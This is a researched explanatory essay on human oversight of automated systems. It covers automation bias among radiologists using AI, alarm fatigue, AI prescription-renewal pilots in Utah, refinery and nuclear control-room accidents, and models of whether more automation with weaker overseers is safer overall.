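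An accident report cannot show how often operators fail. A report on a mistake that a driver missed would read much the same whether drivers caught nine in ten of their cars' mistakes or 999 in 1,000. The report alone also cannot show whether the people involved were unusually bad at the job.

The BEA tackled this last problem by asking whether a different crew would have responded in the same way. It could not tell from the accident flight alone, so it used crew reports and statements to compare Air France 447 with 17 other flights that had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions. Those crews had also found the situation hard to analyse and had rarely used the procedure written for it. Many had thought the stall warning made no sense. The confusion on Air France 447 was therefore fairly normal, and the official procedure was a weak safeguard. But the other crews had survived,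 some by attending to pitch and thrust first, so confusion did not usually lead to disaster.

Comparisons like this are rare because successful oversight is rarely recorded. Ford's driver-monitoring module stores data only when a crash is severe enough to activate the airbag computer, the driver brakes suddenly, or automatic emergency braking engages. A driver who sees a stopped car in time and calmly changes lanes triggers none of these. Crash records have gaps too. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum, and the module that should have saved the forward camera's pictures had recorded nothing. The NTSB thinks NHTSA's records of such crashes are probably incomplete.

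The driver who swerved around the Honda in San Antonio is in the official record only because the next car hit it.

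## Does the same problem arise in medicine and industrial plants?

Medicine and industrial plants also depend on people overseeing machines, but they differ from transport in four ways that affect how oversight fails. For example, a driver who misses a machine's mistake may find out within seconds, while a radiologist who wrongly agrees with an AI system that a mammogram is normal may find out three years later, when the woman returns with a tumour, or never.

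| | Aircraft and cars | Medicine | Refineries and reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Often seconds | Seconds in intensive care, days for a scan or a prescription | Often minutes to hours |
| Is stopping safe? | Sometimes for a car, not for an aircraft in flight | Usually for a decision, not for a ventilator | Often, but a reactor still needs cooling |
| How errors come to light | Usually at once | Often months or years later | Through instruments, which may be wrong |
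| Who the operator is | Trained pilots, ordinary drivers | Clinicians, sometimes patients | Trained crews |

Slow feedback makes it hard for clinicians to learn how far to trust a machine. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, and 0.6% of them, or about 30, show cancer. If her AI system misses one in ten of those cancers, it misses three a year. Unless she spots them herself, she has no reason to think the system missed anything.

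### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

A radiologist reading a mammogram does not have to take over suddenly from a machine, and can spend another minute on a difficult image. Radiology is therefore a good field for testing whether people defer to machines even when they are not rushed.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table combines the study's results with the group sizes given in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

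| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On these averages, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% of the 40 test images correctly, and the very experienced ones about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at an image would have scored 70%.

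The experiment probably overstates the harm a real system would do. The researchers made up the suggestions, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. The experiment also compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, and right advice presumably raised radiologists' scores. A radiologist with no advice might have got well under 80% of the 12 difficult cases right, because experts often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories.

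A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, using a commercial AI system only the second time. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

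The AI's false alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without AI, and two with it. The AI had marked three places on that image but gave them suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

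Taib and colleagues deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes, and the readers always used AI in the second round, so some of the change could have another cause. But a fall from about ten of 14 cancers detected to five or six is large. When the AI misses a cancer, nothing prompts the reader to look there, because the area looks like any other unmarked part of the breast. Skitka's participants likewise had no prompt to look for the events that their decision aid failed to announce.

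*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an eye-tracking study, found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This way of searching is efficient when the AI has marked the cancer, but it may make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer the AI has not marked.

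Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings made by either an AI system or another radiologist. Their odds of correcting a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, and they corrected more errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading. Most of this extra scrutiny went into rejecting the AI's false alarms. Across both AI and human first readings, they reversed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI had raised many more false alarms.

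### Does experience protect people?

Experience helped in the 2023 experiment, and it has helped more in some studies since. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries, on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless spot, the share of ratings that confidently ruled out an aneurysm fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30 among inexperienced readers, but stayed at 19 in 30 among very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI, going from finding 69% of the real aneurysms to finding all of them.

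*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divide among 20 trainee radiologists who read written case descriptions. Wrong AI risk estimates cut the junior trainees' accuracy in choosing what to do next from 77.3% to 45.3%, while the senior trainees' accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

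These results are hard to reconcile with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are as vulnerable as anyone. A possible explanation is that expertise helps people judge what the machine shows them, such as a marked spot or a stated risk, but helps less when they must search for what it left out. Taib and colleagues' readers were highly experienced and still missed the unmarked cancers. However, the groups are tiny, with three very experienced readers in one study and five in another.

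General training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from a chatbot's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in three of the six cases. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 23 percentage points, twice the overall gap.

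A follow-up trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added a traffic-light rating to each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three other AI models. Together with a reminder of the chatbot's general accuracy, this raised the doctors' scores by 7.6 percentage points. The ratings seem more promising than telling people to be careful because they direct scrutiny to particular answers, but they will not help if all the models make the same mistake.

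Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study felt they would have to follow up whatever the AI marked, even if they doubted it, because of what might happen in court if they were wrong. This reason for deferring to the AI has nothing to do with attention, so better displays will not change it.

These findings show that a radiologist's signature is weaker evidence of an independent check than it seems. AI may still improve screening overall, as a large Swedish trial suggests.

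### Alarm fatigue

Complacency develops around machines that are quiet and usually right. Hospital monitors cause the opposite problem, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. The monitors sound so often, and for so little reason, that staff stop responding quickly.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. They checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

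An alarm can also be accurate but useless, for example when a child's heart rate briefly crosses a limit and returns to normal by itself. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms nurses had heard in the previous two hours, the more slowly they responded to the next one. Responding slowly is reasonable when so few alarms require action, but it delays help for the patients who need it.

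A similar problem arises with computer warnings about drugs. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors in outpatient clinics overrode about half of the warnings they received when prescribing. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate. A high override rate is therefore not enough to tell whether doctors are ignoring good warnings or the software is giving bad ones.

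There is usually a sensible reason for each alarm. Manufacturers set a monitor's limits to avoid missing emergencies, because a missed emergency is worse for them than a false alarm. But nobody is responsible for the total number of alarms that reach one nurse. Hospitals can reduce that number. Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms on its heart-monitoring wards by 89%, mostly by changing default limits and silencing alarms that nobody needed to act on.

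### Decisions that no clinician reviews

Some medical systems now act without a clinician's review. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The clinic acts on the result without a specialist looking at the images. If the software finds more than mild damage, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise the patient comes back in a year.

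In the trial behind that decision, the software detected 87.2% of patients with the condition and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. About 24% of the patients had the condition, so for every 1,000 patients, the software would miss about 31 cases and refer about 71 people unnecessarily. A specialist would soon see the people referred unnecessarily, but the missed cases would have to be caught at the next yearly test or by patients noticing a change in their own sight.

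Other checks restrict which cases the software decides. The FDA limited it to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinal damage, and the software rejects photographs that are too poor to assess. The arrangement is tolerable largely because the disease usually develops slowly and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination.

Utah is testing an AI service that makes treatment decisions. In January 2026 it agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. State and federal laws do not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it will not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

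The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out the state's plan to withdraw human review of AI prescription renewals in three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample.

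Several safeguards apply throughout. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any time. Patients must still see a physician regularly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report to the state every month and preserves patients' right to seek compensation for harm.

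In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Around that time, the state's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to assess the cases in which its AI and a physician disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse.

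Yesil (2026) reports in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that by October, physicians had agreed with the AI in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. Yesil points out that agreement does not prove that patients avoid harm. The radiology experiments also suggest that physicians who see the AI's recommendation before deciding may agree because of it. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the physicians decided before seeing the recommendation. The kind of disagreement also matters, because a patient can be injured if the AI allows a renewal that a doctor would have refused, whereas refusing one that a doctor would have allowed causes inconvenience.

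In the second phase, a physician who checks a renewal the next day can often still correct a mistake, because the wrong blood-pressure tablet will rarely hurt anyone within hours. The third phase removes that protection for most patients. Random sampling can show that the system as a whole is getting worse, but it does little for a patient whose renewal is not in the sample. Sampling also detects rare errors poorly. If physicians check 300 renewals and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 100 are dangerous. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks with no dangerous renewals.

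Utah has since approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). One covers first prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). With every renewal, a doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, but a first prescription lacks that safeguard.

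### Control rooms and alarm floods

In a refinery, thousands of sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels. Automatic controllers use these readings to adjust valves and pumps and hold each quantity near its target. A few operators in a control room follow the process on screens, change the targets when necessary, and send colleagues outside to look at equipment. If a reading crosses a limit, an alarm alerts the operators that they need to act. If the reading goes well past the limit, a separate automatic system may shut the equipment down.

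Plant operators usually have longer to respond than a driver does, but one fault can set off many alarms. When a pump stops, the flow drops, one vessel fills, the next one empties and temperatures drift, and each change may have its own alarm. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operators can deal with them. Under the US industry standard, ISA-18.2, a flood starts when one operator receives ten or more alarms in ten minutes.

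The best-known example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. The UK's Health and Safety Executive reported on it in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997). That morning lightning started a fire and disturbed several parts of the plant. Operators shut down most of it but kept one unit, the catalytic cracker, running. The control system showed an outlet valve on one of the unit's vessels as open when it was shut. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel, overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, some five hours after the first disturbance. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

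In the last 11 minutes the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The important ones were hard to pick out because the refinery had given most of its alarms a high priority. No screen gave an overview of the process that would have shown how much more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

The operators had five hours, so the accident does not show that they were too slow. They used the time badly because the control room gave them only fragments of information. The investigators also criticised the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a refinery can stop, but stopping costs money and carries its own hazards, so operators are tempted to keep going during a disturbance.

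Companies still use a guide to alarm systems that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, published in 1999. Under the guide, an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in normal operation, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major disturbance, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes. If the Milford Haven operators split their alarms evenly, each had about 125 in ten minutes.

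By the same measure, an intensive care nurse with two patients gets an alarm about every four minutes at the rate Drew and colleagues recorded. The comparison is rough because many hospital alarms stop by themselves. Still, refineries set a design target for the number of alarms that reach one person, and hospitals would probably benefit from doing the same.

### Three Mile Island

Like the Milford Haven accident, the famous earlier accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania involved a misleading valve. Early on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied cooling water failed, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

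A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. That level was high, partly because steam was forming elsewhere in the system. The operators concluded that there was too much water and turned down the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

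More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the lights and alarms did not show the critical pressures and coolant levels, and that a single-line printer reported the plant's status too slowly to be useful. The operators had one good clue, a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve. But the valve had been leaking for some time, so they were used to seeing high readings there.

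The automatic cooling was responding correctly until the operators overrode it, and more human control would not have helped people who misunderstood the state of the reactor. Goedicke and colleagues are therefore only half right to blame a design philosophy that sidelined human control. The operators were awake, licensed and watching closely, and they had hours to respond. The accident shows that this is not enough if a display indicates the command sent to a machine instead of what the machine has done.

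### Reactors that can wait

Stopping a nuclear reactor does not make it safe straight away. The chain reaction ends within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 1% of full power several hours later. In a large reactor that is tens of megawatts, enough to melt the core if it is not cooled.

Some newer designs are therefore meant to remove the heat without prompt human action. In the Westinghouse AP1000, two of which run in Georgia, gravity and natural circulation move the cooling water, and heat escapes through the steel wall of the containment building. Westinghouse designed it to stay safe for 72 hours after an accident with no operator action and no mains or diesel power. Physical effects can also slow the reaction itself. In 1986, engineers at EBR-II, an experimental reactor in Idaho, blocked the automatic shutdown and turned off the main cooling pumps at full power. The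 fuel and coolant heated up and expanded, which slowed the reaction until the reactor settled at a safe temperature.

These designs address the problem Bainbridge described more directly than better training could, because nobody has to diagnose anything in the first few minutes. People must still refill the AP1000's water tanks after three days and maintain the valves that start the cooling. They must also leave working safety systems on, unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, who turned one off.

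US staffing rules were written for the older kind of plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordinarily requires at least two licensed operators and two licensed senior operators on each shift at a site with one running reactor. In 2021 it accepted NuScale's plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 of the company's small, passively cooled reactors from one control room.

In October 2024 the NRC proposed a broader framework for advanced reactors, known as Part 53. It would replace fixed staffing numbers with a plan that each company has to justify. If a company can show that its plant needs no human action to keep an accident within safety limits, it could train and qualify its own operators, who would not need individual NRC licences. Someone would still have to be responsible for the reactor at all times and be able to shut it down. Basing the number and skill of staff on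 what the design requires of them is more logical than using a ratio of people to machines. It also makes safety depend heavily on the analysis used to show that no human action is needed.

In plants that rely on operators, more automation may not make their work easier. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report simulator studies for the NRC in which more automation did not consistently reduce workload.

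### Which parts of the problem carry over

Deference to machines is the clearest parallel with aviation. Radiologists defer even without time pressure or a second task to distract them, so busy cockpits cannot be the only cause. Overload also occurs in hospitals and refineries, where it is, if anything, worse than in airliners.

The takeover problem applies only partly to medicine and industrial plants. It arises wherever a process keeps running, as in a reactor, an operating theatre or a ventilated patient, but a doctor reviewing a scan or a prescription has no running process to take over. Loss of skill probably occurs in these fields too, though the Polish colonoscopy study is weak evidence for it.

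The same problem arises across these fields, but the remedies transfer less easily. A screening programme can have a second person read every image, and a pharmacy can hold a doubtful prescription until the morning. A reactor's designers can give operators three days to respond by including a tank of cooling water. A car at 70 mph allows no time for a second reading or a long delay, so evidence that delayed review works for prescriptions does little to show whether remote assistance can work on a motorway. Medicine also has a weakness of its own, because its mistakes stay hidden. A clinic that wants to know whether its doctors still catch the machine's errors has to check deliberately, for example by tracing cancers that appear after a clear scan or by mixing images with known cancers into the day's work.

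## Is a more automated system safer overall if its overseer is weaker?

Automation can make a system safer even when it weakens oversight. An overseer who misses most of a machine's failures does little harm if the machine almost never fails. Lift passengers, for example, are not expected to watch the controller, and watching it would not make them safer.

Someone who takes this view can accept nearly everything in the previous sections, because the number of people killed or hurt is what ultimately matters. A regulator who holds back a reliable machine until its overseers are attentive may cause more deaths than those overseers would prevent.

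### Failures multiplied by misses

A small model makes this objection easier to test. Suppose an accident happens whenever the machine fails and the person overseeing it misses the failure. Then:

accidents = hours of operation × failures per hour × share of failures the person misses

The table applies this to three invented systems, which fail once in 1,000 hours, once in 10,000 hours and once in a million hours.

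| System | Failures per 100,000 hours | Share missed | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic machine, attentive overseer | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Better machine, inattentive overseer | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Excellent machine, no overseer | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |

The better machine is ten times as reliable as the basic one but has more accidents, because its overseer misses 14 times as large a share of its failures. It would have to be more than 14 times as reliable to have fewer accidents.

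An overseer can miss at most 100% of failures, which is 20 times the 5% that the attentive overseer missed. Any machine more than 20 times as reliable as the basic one must therefore have fewer accidents, even if nobody is watching it. More generally, if the original overseer misses a share *m* of failures, a machine more than 1/*m* times as reliable will always be safer, even with no overseer. The better the original overseer, the more reliable the unwatched machine has to be. It must be more than twice as reliable if the overseer misses half of all failures, and more than 1,000 times as reliable if the overseer misses one in 1,000.

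In the model, the objection is correct if the machine is good enough. Smaller improvements are dangerous because they make the machine reliable enough that people stop checking it, while it still fails often enough to need checking.

It can also be hard to tell whether a machine has got past that stage. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million hours, its owners would need about three million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 machines running day and night would take about four months to reach that total, and if the software changed significantly during that time, the earlier hours might no longer be good evidence.

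### What the model leaves out

The model treats all accidents as equally bad. If engineers remove the frequent minor failures first, the remaining ones may be worse on average. If each accident with the new machine does three times as much harm as one with the old, the new machine must be more than 60 times as reliable as the old one, rather than 20 times, before its owners can be sure that harm will fall even without an overseer.

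It also assumes that people only ever help, which favours keeping them. The operators at Three Mile Island turned down emergency cooling that was working correctly. If the overseers of the excellent machine wrongly overrode it once in a million hours and caused an accident each time, they would add 0.1 accidents per 100,000 hours, as many as they could prevent by catching every failure.

Total accidents can also rise while accidents per hour fall. If automation halves the accident rate but makes travel so cheap that people travel three times as much, there will be 50% more accidents. Whether society is worse off depends on what the extra trips replace. For example, someone who takes a robotaxi instead of riding a motorcycle is probably safer.

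The share of failures people miss can rise without anyone becoming less attentive. Suppose 95 of the basic machine's 100 failures are obvious and five are subtle, and the overseer catches all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. Engineers then fix 90 of the obvious failures. The machine now fails a tenth as often, and the overseer misses 50% of its failures instead of 5%. There are still five accidents, so the system is no safer, because the overseer was already catching every failure the engineers fixed.

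### When person and machine miss the same things

People often estimate the value of a human check by multiplying the machine's miss rate by the person's, which is right only if the two kinds of miss are independent. If they are, a machine that misses 1% of hazards and a person who misses 5% will together miss one hazard in 2,000.

Out of 1,000 hazards, the machine would miss ten and the person 50. If their misses are independent, both would miss about one hazard in 2,000. But if fog or poor image quality makes the same cases hard for both, the person could miss all ten of the hazards that the machine misses. The pair would then miss ten in 1,000, 20 times as many as if their misses were independent, and the human check would add nothing. The overlap could also be zero, if the person easily spots the hazards that are hard for the machine. The overlap cannot be calculated from the two error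 rates alone, so the figure used in the model has to come from testing people on the cases where the machine actually fails.

The mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues is one of the few to do this. When readers used the AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than when they worked without it, so their misses became more like the AI's.

A shared task can have the same effect. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. Four AI models mentioned the second finding almost every time when free to report everything significant. When told to work up the nodule in detail, they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of scenarios, depending on the model. Similarly, in an earlier experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed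 to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had added.

If a doctor focused on a nodule asks the AI about it, both may pass over the collapsed lung beside it. This is a prediction, because Shin did not test doctors and AI together. Some of the study's instructions were also unusually narrow, and one leading model reported dangerous findings regardless. The remedy that worked was a second AI process asked to look for anything left out, which recovered every omitted finding in 24 scenarios. A useful second check needs to start from a different question, as this one did.

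### Does more automation make people worse at handling failures?

The model's middle row depends on people missing many more failures as the machine does more. Human-factors researchers call a version of this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation should improve results while it works but make them worse when it fails.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for the lumberjack effect, a 2014 meta-analysis that most of them co-wrote. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked people's results from worst to best, and calculated how closely the two orders matched. A score of +1 means that more automation always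 went with better results, and −1 that it always went with worse ones.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |

All three averages differed significantly from zero, though the one for situation awareness only just did. Results varied a good deal between experiments. Nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown. With more automation, people did worse in five of them, practically the same in three, and better in one.

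The drawbacks seemed to appear mainly when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. A monitor that points out faults crosses that boundary if it also selects the response instead of leaving that to the operator. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side, more automation correlated with better normal performance (.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−.90).

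That last figure is striking, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The idea behind it is still plausible, because operators who have to choose each action keep doing the active processing that Endsley and Kiris thought automation takes away.

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports the same trade-off in a later experiment at Idaho National Laboratory. People ran a simulated chemical plant by hand, with full automation, or with one of two arrangements in between. More automation kept the plant closer to its targets in normal conditions but led to poorer awareness and control after a fault. The researchers had hoped that letting people choose which tasks to automate would bring the benefits without the drawbacks. This arrangement gave better normal performance than the other in-between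 one, but it did not improve awareness or the handling of faults.

### The dispute over professional operators

Le Blanc and colleagues made their plant simple enough for psychology students to operate after a little training. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that the meta-analysis also relies heavily on students. Only four of its 18 experiments used non-students, and those four barely support the lumberjack effect. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect.

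Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank real systems by degree of automation. A pilot can switch the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the navigation computer on and off in many combinations, and it is often unclear which combination is more automated. They cite an FAA working group that found several airlines had given up rigid definitions of automation levels after trying them in service.

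*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerised system that did varying amounts of the work for them. During each scenario a relief valve stuck open, as one did at Three Mile Island. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The degree of automation had no measurable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the fault.

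Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the procedure system never gave wrong advice or shut down. An aid that keeps working might well help people manage a fault somewhere else. With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and routine performance was not measured for comparison with performance after the fault. The operators reported more trouble staying in the loop when the automation did more.

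The rise in situation awareness is also hard to interpret, because it was measured by having the crews rate, after each scenario, how important various plant readings had been. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. That seems a strong objection, since the operators at Three Mile Island would presumably have rated the relief valve as important.

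Their complaint about the valve is only partly convincing. The autopilot on Air France 447 did not malfunction either, but the crew still had to cope without it. An experiment that counted only errors by the automation itself would leave out many situations where operators have to take over. The nuclear study still cannot show whether professionals notice bad advice from a highly automated system, because theirs never gave any.

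In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion that designers of complex systems should not rely on the lumberjack effect. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on performance. The debate was still going in 2024. One critic argued that a stuck valve could hardly have surprised the crews after the first scenario, since they met one in all four. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the solution was far from obvious and that some crews never found it.

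Another commentator suggested Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly results support the absence of an effect. A nonsignificant result from a conventional test could mean either that there is no effect or that there is too little data to detect one.

Experiments have not yet established how much worse professionals become at catching rare failures in their own jobs. Many experiments present several failures in one session, while real operators may go years without a serious one, so the results probably overestimate how well operators catch failures. But the failures in these experiments also often have no cause that a participant could learn to recognise. Real operators learn the conditions in which their equipment tends to malfunction, and in this respect the results probably underestimate them.

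Even taken at face value, the meta-analysis does not show whether automation makes systems safer, because rank correlations show the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size. The same correlation could come from a rise in the overseer's miss rate from 5% to 6% or from 5% to 70%. With a machine ten times as reliable, the smaller rise would cut accidents from 5 to 0.6 per 100,000 hours, while the larger one would increase them to 7.

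### Jets that limit their pilots

Accident records get around this gap because they count the harm that neither the machine nor the people prevented. Commercial jets have the longest record. Airbus sorts these jets into four generations by technology. The third introduced electronic displays and computerised navigation. In the fourth, which began with the A320 in 1988, pilots fly through computers that normally prevent them from stalling the aircraft or exceeding other limits, a function known as flight envelope protection.

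Each generation of jets has been safer than the last. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2017* put the fatal accident rate of fourth-generation jets at less than one in 10 million flights, half the third generation's rate. The drop is much larger for loss of control in flight, which envelope protection should prevent. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the fourth generation's rate of fatal accidents of this kind is 91% lower than the third's. By the end of 2025, fourth-generation jets had made more than 293 million flights and had gone ten years without a fatal loss-of-control accident.

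Airbus, which sells fourth-generation jets, credits their technology for the drop in accidents. Fatal airliner crashes are difficult to hide, so the counts are probably sound, but the explanation is open to question. Newer jets also benefited from better training, air traffic control and maintenance, and the airlines that buy them may differ from those that fly older models. But if these general improvements explained the whole drop, every kind of accident would probably have fallen by a similar amount. Loss-of-control accidents fell much more, which suggests that envelope protection contributed substantially, even allowing for the different years that the two figures cover.

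Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* reports that the total number of accidents has continued to fall each decade, despite the growth in air traffic.

The record is therefore good evidence against the idea that more automation must make flying more dangerous by weakening pilots. Whatever skills pilots have lost, the combination of pilot and machine has become safer. But all those flights had pilots on board, so the record can't show how the same aircraft would have done without them. It also doesn't show how many more accidents fully practised pilots would have prevented.

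Envelope protection is also an unusual kind of automation because the pilot keeps flying while the system guards against the pilot's mistakes. Unlike an autopilot, which the pilot must monitor for errors, it requires little vigilance unless it stops working. Air France 447, a fourth-generation jet, lost its stall protection just when its crew needed it.

### A randomised trial of mammography

Medicine offers a fairer comparison because researchers can randomly assign patients to automation. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, half had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

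*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. The AI group also had much less human checking. Earlier results had shown a 44% cut in the number of readings by radiologists, according to a report on the trial by ecancer (2026).

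The percentages make the benefit to patients look more certain than it is. They measure the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found then or before the next screening. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two groups were the same size, these figures imply that AI-supported screening found about 29% more cancers. Most of the rise in this share therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial is strong evidence that screening did not get worse with less human reading, but weaker evidence that the change prevented serious illness.

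This result is compatible with radiologists deferring to the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women at a screening programme have 1,000 cancers and the AI misses 100. If the radiologists' detection of those 100 falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in Taib and colleagues' experiment, they will miss 32 cancers that they would have found without the AI. The programme will still find more cancers overall if the AI helps them detect more than 32 of the other 900 that they would otherwise have missed. A trial that compares totals will show only the net effect.

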